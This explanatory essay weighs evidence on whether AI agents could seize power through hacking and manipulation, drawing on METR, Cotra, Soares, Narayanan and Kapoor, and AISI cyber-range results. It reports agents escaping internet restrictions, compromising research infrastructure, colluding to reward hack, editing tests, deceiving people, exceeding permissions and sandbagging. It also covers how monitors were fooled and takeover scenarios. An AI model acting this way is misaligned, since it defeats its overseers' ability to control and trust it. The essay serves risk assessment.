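# Hacking and manipulation by AI systems, and the limits of current models in long real-world tasks

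## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could take power away from humans rest on two abilities: breaking into computers, and deceiving or manipulating people. An AI system has no body, so in these arguments it acts through other computers and the people who read its messages. By breaking into machines, it might obtain money, hardware and a place to run where nobody can switch it off. It might also deceive or persuade people into helping it, or at least keep them from interfering. Researchers disagree sharply about how close today's systems are to doing any of this, partly because people use the same words for different claims.

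### The basic terms

The systems at issue are mostly language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. This lets them answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. A language model becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps without approving each one.

Suppose a small building firm sets up an agent to pay its bills. Each morning the agent opens the firm's inbox, compares new invoices with the order book and sends payments from the firm's account. The firm is the agent's operator, meaning a person or organisation that runs or deploys an AI system and can instruct, change or stop it.

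Before trusting the agent, the firm might test it on a hundred old invoices for which it already knows the right payments. This test is a small benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. If the agent gets 95 right, a firm with 400 invoices a month would still have about twenty mistakes to find. A score from one run is also a poor measure of reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. If the agent fails on the same five awkward invoices every time, the bookkeeper can learn to check those by hand, but mistakes on a different five each time would be much harder to catch.

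A multi-step intrusion is a break-in that needs a chain of successful actions, from first access to final goal. A thief robbing the building firm by computer might have to get into an employee's laptop, then the office network, then the payment system. A failure at any step could end the attempt or alert the staff.

Takeover means AI systems gaining power that humans can no longer take back. An agent that emptied a firm's bank account would do real harm, but this would not be takeover, because the firm could still switch it off and call the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, uses the related term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its discussion of loss of control leaves out the slower possibility that people hand over so many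 decisions that their oversight has little effect.

### AI as attacker and AI as target

The claim that AI could be dangerous through hacking and manipulation can mean two things. The AI may be the attacker, which gains power by breaking into systems or manipulating its operators. It may also be the target, which outsiders hack or manipulate through the people and organisations that operate it, and then use for their own purposes. At the building firm, the agent would be an attacker if it hid payments from the bookkeeper to keep control of the account. It would be a target if it started paying a fraudster who had talked the bookkeeper into changing its instructions.

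Most of the dispute is about AI systems as attackers. Fraudsters and spies have always targeted people with access to what they want, so we can expect them to target AI systems too. Experts disagree more about whether an AI could itself take power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

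Some cases fall in between. Someone could deliberately build or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of restrictions. The AI would then be using its skill to pursue a goal that a human chose. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue for separating misuse by people from risks that arise within the AI, because the remedies differ. They also point out that tests of some abilities, such as persuasion, are useful for studying both. That seems right, and it makes evidence about ability more valuable in one respect than evidence about motive, because a skilled AI is a concern whoever chose its goal, while its own motives matter only if it is acting for itself.

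### Where the argument came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, informally tested an early version of the claim in 2002. A common proposal then was to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with a text link to one person as its only contact with the world. Yudkowsky argued that a "transhuman" mind, one that thinks faster and better than any human, would talk that person into letting it out. Yudkowsky played the AI in a private chat, with a doubter as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. Yudkowsky agreed to pay $10 for failing in the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and $20 in the second, against David McFadzean that July.

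Both gatekeepers let the "AI" out. Yudkowsky later played three more games, with thousands of dollars on offer, and won one and lost two. Nobody else knows how he won, because the players agreed to keep their conversations secret. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they suggest that a person who cannot imagine giving in may give in anyway. However, a human played the AI, and the rules left the decision to one gatekeeper with no colleagues to consult, which a real laboratory could arrange differently.

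The philosopher Nick Bostrom included hacking and manipulation in a much fuller scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Hacking would let the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and social manipulation would let it win supporters. Either might also free it from human control.

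Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI in his scenario reaches this level by becoming good at improving itself, then improving so fast that it may acquire any superpowers it still lacks. It prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, then carries out its plan openly.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such dominance. He asked whether a superintelligence among humans might be like an elephant among mice, with a far larger brain but no dominance over them.

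Hacking and persuasion are ways an AI could gain power, but they don't explain why it would want power. Carlsmith (2021) addresses that question in a six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He argues that if people build agents much more intelligent than themselves, and the agents have faulty objectives, the agents would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans as a means to those objectives, whatever they are.

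In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered an AI about as able as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, rather than a superhuman one. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one would have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That would be roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

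In the scenario, the copies then find security holes in their owners' servers, recruit human allies with promises or threats, and set up somewhere safe from shutdown, where they build up their numbers and resources. Karnofsky asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would all work together against humanity. This is a strong assumption, and readers asked why systems built for different purposes would share a goal, and whether rivalry among them might give humans time to react. Karnofsky thought the answer was unclear, but considered shared goals reasonably likely among AIs trained in very similar ways.

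These assumptions about ability determine what evidence could bear on each argument. No measurement of today's models could refute Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because both were writing about a mind far beyond any that exists. Such measurements matter more for Karnofsky's argument. If many AIs with human-level skill are enough, it matters a great deal how well agents already break into networks and persuade people, and whether they can stay on track through a long task.

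### Ability, inclination and success

Any step towards takeover raises three separate questions: whether an AI system can do it, whether it would try, and whether it would succeed against people who respond. A system that is able to do something dangerous might never try, and might fail if it did. Arguments about AI risk often confuse these questions. For example, some people conclude that a model is dangerous because it threatened a user, though the threat is evidence about its inclination. When an agent botches a simple purchase, others conclude that nobody need worry about its motives, but the mistake is evidence about its ability.

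The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar division. For humans to lose control, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the chance. The setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Even with the same model, the building firm's agent is more dangerous if it is allowed to send payments than if it is only allowed to read invoices.

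METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the same three-way split. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether they could launch a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without the knowledge or permission of the organisation that hosts them. It assessed means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let it succeed). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. A yes-or-no answer to whether AI agents could go rogue would have left out the most useful part of that finding. METR had unusual access to confidential information, but participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without explanation.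 METR also admits to holding back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

Success is the hardest of the three to study, because it depends on how the defenders respond. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, puts hacking first in a list of seven ways an AI might gain power, and cites what human hackers have already done. Thieves took $624 million from a cryptocurrency network, and nobody noticed for six days. The Stuxnet virus destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. These cases are good evidence that skilled attackers can do great damage, but weaker evidence about takeover, since neither the thieves nor the makers of Stuxnet gained lasting power over a society.

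A reader of the 80,000 Hours article pressed this objection further, arguing that plans work because people have tried things and learned from their mistakes, and nobody has practice at subjugating all of humanity at once. A fast takeover would therefore go wrong somewhere, and a slow one would leave time for rival AIs to appear. Karnofsky partially answered this by suggesting that AIs could behave well while they waited for a good opportunity, much as a population can go from grumbling to revolution rather quickly. The answer is partial because AIs that wait would still lack practice, even though humans would see fewer failed attempts.

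The main subjects here are ability and success. Inclination is covered where it affects measurements of either one. In some experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score might therefore reflect a lack of skill or a reluctance to show it.

### What a good test would look like

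Uuk and colleagues ask of each study in their review whether the test measures the intended property, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold in the real world. For example, a model might solve 80 out of 100 puzzles in a hacking test. If the solutions were already on the internet, the model may have memorised them. If every puzzle takes a single step, the test leaves out the chaining of steps that makes a real intrusion difficult. And if nobody is guarding the practice computers, a high score is a poor guide to how the model would do on a network whose staff are watching for intruders.

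The review covers 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, and eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep running). Three of the researchers scored each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that there is some evidence for it but the evidence has serious limitations. This rating is not an estimate of probability. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. With stricter scoring, five of the other seven properties would also be rated "speculative".

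Most importantly, none of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to the real world. Results from artificial scenarios, whether frightening or reassuring, may not hold in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues add that their sample probably leans towards striking positive findings, because those attract attention, yet the case still came out weak. They also warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, no one would test a model's abilities on a working power grid. The evidence may therefore be thin because researchers can't safely run the tests, rather than because the AI lacks the abilities.

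Accidents can provide some evidence that planned tests cannot, and they can quickly make an assessment outdated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. That July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests, and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such an accident is realistic, but nobody designed its conditions for measurement, and these models were running with reduced safeguards.

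## Three views of how close current systems are

By late 2026, people who had studied much of the same evidence still disagreed about how close AI systems were to being able to take power. Some think AI systems are quickly gaining the abilities they would need and that few steps remain. METR's assessments support the view that the risk is low for now because the systems can't sustain the effort it would take. A group of computer scientists thinks both camps pay too little attention to institutions and to how hard it is to act reliably in the real world.

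### The abilities are arriving fast

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, then wrote that, in her personal view, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier.

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In a typical public case from early 2026, a single agent edited the tests it was supposed to pass or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, by comparison, more than a thousand agents worked together to cheat, in projects that lasted longer than any single agent's run.

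Cotra's argument starts from what these agents were inclined to do. She sees a jump in how many agents were involved, how much they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how deceptive they were. She argues that another such jump could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. She also expects abilities to keep improving extremely fast, so that the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep one running within about six months, or around the end of February 2027.

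That forecast covers only the first stage of a takeover, but some readers thought it covered the whole takeover. One reader listed ways a takeover could happen, including a robot coup and the use of nuclear weapons, and objected that most of them would not be available within six months. Cotra later added an explanation of how the remaining stages might go, and she calls those stages plausible rather than likely.

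Once a rogue deployment existed, its agents could bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to make them loyal to it. These models could help weaken the company's security and monitoring, making the group harder to find and easier to enlarge. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more and more of its work to AI, including the development of the next models. The group might end up controlling both the company's operations and the AI systems it builds. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the group could use them to seize power by force.

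In this story, humans supply the computers, build the better models and hand over the decisions, all without noticing what has gone wrong. So the later stages depend on how companies and governments behave as well as on what the agents can do, and the six-month forecast is little help in estimating how long those stages would take.

The 50% figure is Cotra's impression of how far the incident had gone from ordinary cheating toward takeover, not a probability. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and the second half could be much harder than the first. Cheating on a test requires fooling a scoring program, but staying hidden for months requires fooling people who can change their methods once they become suspicious.

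Cotra replies that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky, because they were worried about the automated scorer rather than human investigators. She thinks they could easily have followed a longer-term plan if they had been focused on fooling people. If that is right, the next such group could be much harder to discover, and the public might not get another warning as clear as this one. But this is the least tested part of her argument, because the agents' record covers what they did to a scorer. We can only guess how well the same skills would work against a suspicious security team.

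A month later, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, described the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", to put it generously. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She concluded that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead. I think this is a good reason to distrust reassurance, but it also makes a six-month forecast of danger hard to support.

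Nate Soares reaches an alarming conclusion without relying on a date. He runs a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks humans in every area, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), first published in The New York Times, he calls the July break-in "GPT's first felony", using the name of OpenAI's models.

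Soares argues that nobody has worked out how to make an AI care about humanity. Developers can train a model to do well at a task, but it may do the task in a way they would hate. He thinks the recent break-ins show that AI agents are willing to grab resources that help them with a task. In July the resource was internet access. Later it might be energy, computing power, or people who trust the agents and could help them escape or copy themselves. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he says. In his view, that trajectory ends with AI systems replacing humans as the smartest species on the planet.

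He thinks the problem is ultimately an engineering one that people could solve with enough time, and he wants a global agreement to slow AI development. The article's author adds that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to regulate nuclear weapons while they were rivals.

This argument is better evidence of where AI systems are heading than of how close they are. An agent that will take internet access when that helps with a test may well take other things when they help with other goals, but that doesn't mean it can get them. A flaw in a company's software can be enough to get an agent online. There is no similar shortcut to taking over a power station, which has staff, locks and an owner who would try to regain control. Soares could accept all of this and still want to slow AI development, because he is worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

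### The systems are too weak to keep it going

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered agents in use between mid-February and mid-March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why these agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

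The first reason for this verdict is that agents' abilities are uneven. METR found that when progress is easy to check, as it is in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws, agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code, and agents have done this for programs that would take a person weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth, and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need once somebody started looking for it.

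Besides using benchmark scores, METR set the agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight, and collected information from the companies about how they used agents in their own work. It also took the absence of certain evidence as a sign that agents could not yet hide from a determined investigation, since one might expect such an ability to show in their performance elsewhere. This is reasonable, although absence is weaker evidence about stealth than about most abilities, because agents that are good at hiding could also hide the signs of it.

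The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that lies about whether its code works is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but it has no obvious reason to keep a secret operation going after the task ends.

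Monitoring systems in real use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and some could be switched off or fooled. To test them, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same.

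The reason is that a human can plan silently, while the most capable models still had to work through hard problems in a written chain of thought, which a monitor can read. METR says that if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This gives defenders an advantage only as long as models need to write down their plans and the writing reflects what they are actually doing.

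METR and Cotra disagree less than their headlines suggest. METR described what agents could do in March, while Cotra predicted what they would be able to do by the following February. METR also wrote in May that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers do not want. In October, METR assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and efforts to train the models to behave well.

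Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the report's conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

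The disputed document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, explains why many of the other claims depend on this one and would become doubtful if it were false. Tests of a model's character are more believable, and monitoring is more likely to work, if the model can't hide what it is doing.

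Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. All three limitations bear on the claim its case relies on most, that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever it might try. This is called an inability argument, and it is only as reliable as the measurement of what the system can do.

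That measurement is getting harder. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

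Mistakes like these might give a rogue agent away. But they come from a handful of observations, and it is uncomfortable to rely on them for reassurance when the ordinary tests can no longer provide it. METR was reassured partly because Mythos 5 looked like a roughly normal advance on earlier models, which a little private evidence from Anthropic also suggested.

After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, at tasks whose results are easy to verify. One of the main reasons was its strong performance on a challenge to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could probably not fully automate AI research and development.

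Automated AI research could make assessments of AI ability go out of date within months, because AI systems would speed up the work of building their successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

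The case for low risk therefore seems strong for the models METR examined but rather fragile for others. It doesn't show that agents face a lasting obstacle. METR has stated these limits unusually clearly, and people who cite its verdicts as general reassurance leave them out.

### Institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual picture of advanced AI as a separate species with its own plans. They call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will change the world as those inventions did, through people who build products with it, learn to use it, and reorganise their work around it.

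One premise is that a technique can exist long before it has much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails innovation by decades, largely for safety reasons. Even if a program can read a scan as accurately as a doctor, a hospital still has to work out how the program performs with the hospital's own machines and patients, who is responsible for mistakes, and what staff should do when it breaks down. Making the program more capable would resolve few of these questions.

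Another premise is that an AI needs access as well as intelligence to control something important, and organisations ordinarily grant access gradually. The essay argues that a system would have to show it could work reliably in less important settings long before it was allowed to make highly consequential decisions. The building firm, for example, wouldn't let an agent negotiate a merger if it couldn't pay invoices correctly. A system that badly misread its instructions would therefore usually fail while the harm was still small.

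In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. Most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, where progress has been rapid. Forecasters who extend those results to other tasks may be measuring the wrong thing.

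Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long and messy tasks. An early round tested whether the best agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. This is useful evidence because a research paper has no answer key, and an agent has to decide which question is worth asking and whether its results are any good. But many people who can't write an acceptable research paper could still do a lot of damage with a computer, so failure at research is weaker evidence about danger than about the pace of AI progress.

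Kapoor and colleagues set out the wider dispute as a chart with four quadrants. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. They place many AI executives, who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, among the people who take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles. They also place some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because these critics treat slowing progress as the main way to keep people safe. Soares isn't named, but the description fits him fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

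They concede a good deal. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want regular tests for early warning of it. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They count alignment as one defence among many, but think resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) is the most neglected.

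These concessions put them far from claiming that AI is overhyped. If capable models spread widely, attackers will have them, and society will need better defences whether or not any AI seeks power for itself. They disagree with Cotra about what happens between the arrival of a capable agent and the takeover of an institution. She describes stages that could follow quickly once agents have a hidden foothold. They would expect human organisations to slow the process at every stage, and would want to strengthen the organisations that do.

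I find this argument persuasive for hospitals but less so for break-ins. Institutions adopt technology slowly because somebody has to approve it, pay for it and answer for it when it goes wrong. An intruder doesn't need the institution's approval, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without it. The slow spread of AI through medicine or law is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agent could exploit a flaw in a server.

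The argument is also weaker for AI companies, because they adopt their own products quickly. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies it studied. A rogue deployment could start there, using access that humans had deliberately granted, before hospitals and courts had even begun a pilot. The normal-technology position is much stronger against the end of Cotra's story, where governments and armed forces depend so heavily on AI that whoever controls the systems can seize power. Officials might still let that happen, but they would have to choose many times to adopt AI in the places where mistakes are most dangerous.

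### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the dispute will disappear with time. By March 2027 we should know more about whether agents can establish a lasting rogue deployment, although a successful one might by its nature go unreported. The rest depends on a few questions that evidence can help answer now.

One question is whether success in test intrusions carries over to defended systems, where an agent has to avoid a security team and recover after losing its access. People who think danger is close can point out that agents have already broken into real organisations. Those who think it is further off can reply that breaking in is not the hard part, and that METR found agents weak at stealth and at anticipating opponents. Results from networks where defenders detect intrusions and respond would be the most informative. Even these would not cover the important case of an agent working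 inside an AI company, which starts with some of the access that an outside attacker has to gain.

Persuasion raises a similar problem of scale, since changing somebody's mind a little in a single conversation is easier than getting an employee to break the rules, keep quiet about it and go on helping for months while colleagues ask questions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Soares worries about people who already trust AI agents and might help them without much persuading. If a few willing helpers are enough, an AI that talks to millions of people also doesn't need to be good at winning over any particular one.

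Cotra's scenario requires little persuasion by AI systems. People mostly fail to notice what is going on, and they keep delegating work because the systems are useful. Evidence that AI is bad at sustained manipulation would therefore weaken Soares's account of the next stage more than Cotra's.

Another question is whether reliability over long tasks is catching up with peak ability. METR's results and those of Kapoor and colleagues are compatible. Agents can finish weeks of work when they can check their progress as they go, but they do much worse when they have to judge for themselves what good progress would look like. The disagreement is over which kind of work a takeover resembles. Some parts of a takeover are easy for an agent to check, such as whether a program runs or a password works, but others are hard, such as whether the security team has become suspicious. If the hard-to-check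 parts decide the outcome, rapid progress on coding tasks is a poor guide to how close current systems are to being capable of a takeover.

Finally, people disagree about whether takeover needs one long flawless run. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step plan right. If a single mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds only about 37% of the time. Now suppose the agent can try again after a mistake, and the attempt ends only if defenders notice the mistake. The same agent then succeeds about 90% of the time if defenders notice one mistake in ten, and about 60% of the time if they notice half.

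These numbers are invented, and real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another, but they show why a low reliability score alone can't settle the question. Today's error rates are very reassuring if you imagine takeover as a secret plan that fails at the first slip, but much less so if you imagine thousands of agents making attempts, most of which nobody notices.

The number of attempts can also be misleading. Copies of the same model may make the same mistake, so a thousand copies may provide fewer than a thousand independent chances. A failure that people notice can also change the conditions for every later attempt. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. The forecast depends as much on whether people notice the next failure and keep responding this way as on how often the agents make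 mistakes.

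## How far AI agents get in simulated network intrusions

Researchers build practice networks, known as cyber ranges, and measure how far an AI agent gets in attacking them. Most of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. A model from August 2024 completed fewer than two steps of AISI's first simulated attack on a company. By December 2026, the strongest models were completing a much harder attack every time, though there was no security team to stop them.

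### How a range works

Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, so a model that solves them might still fail to find its way through a large network.

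A cyber range is meant to test whether an agent can find its way around a network. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, one of the institute's range designers says a range should closely resemble the systems evaluators care about, and its network should be complicated enough to require long-term reasoning. An agent may have to back out of a dead end, or realise that something it learned in one part of the network is useful in another.

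AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines across four connected sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

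AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at a range, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It then reports the average number of steps the model completed and how many attempts reached the end.

The step count can overstate a model's progress, because some steps take much longer than others. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the two ranges, reports a best run of 22 out of 32 steps. Those steps make up more than two-thirds of the attack, but would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. AISI also points out that the step count doesn't show whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. That distinction matters for judging whether agents could sustain a takeover.

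### From the first steps to the whole attack

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished The Last Ones or the attack on the industrial range. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

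In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, about as many as the best run by any of the seven earlier models. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps with the same budget. Mythos Preview still failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's conventional computer systems, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

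AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview improved without a new product launch, so a single test before release can miss later gains in capability.

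By July several models could finish the first range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models jointly with AISI (CAISI, 2026). The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best success rates were 6 and 7 out of 10. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, even though it did much worse than the leading models on a test that used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The leading models turned about 20 of these flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which can give an attacker control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Its success on The Last Ones suggests that an agent can get through a badly defended network by persistently exploiting ordinary weaknesses.

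Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar success rates. Two models that each finish 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time by chance, so a result of 6 successes against 3 is weak evidence that one model is better. It is much harder to explain by chance why seven models never succeeded while several later ones succeeded repeatedly.

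AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which gives some reason to be cautious about scores in general.

### What a bigger budget buys

The results depend heavily on the token budget, meaning how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, reported that recent models do better on hacking tasks with a larger budget. Evaluators used to assume that the extra budget would make little difference, because older models tended to get stuck and stay stuck.

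AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the gains from larger token budgets as roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens added five points, the next five would take another 20 million tokens, and the five after that another 40 million. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

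The same pattern appeared on the ranges, where AISI saw no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 went from an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million, or nearly two extra steps for each doubling. At that rate, it would need more than 300 times the 100-million-token budget to average all 32 steps. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85, so an attempt that long would cost roughly $30,000. This projection is crude, since the steps vary in difficulty, but it shows why better models matter more than bigger budgets for the hardest part of the attack. Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview finished the range without a larger budget.

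Bigger budgets still matter a lot because paying for more tokens takes no technical skill. Runs also cost little by the standards of serious crime. In AISI's July comparison, a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, cost about $1.19, although the model didn't get very far.

A small token budget can also make an inability argument look stronger than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most in arguments about takeover.

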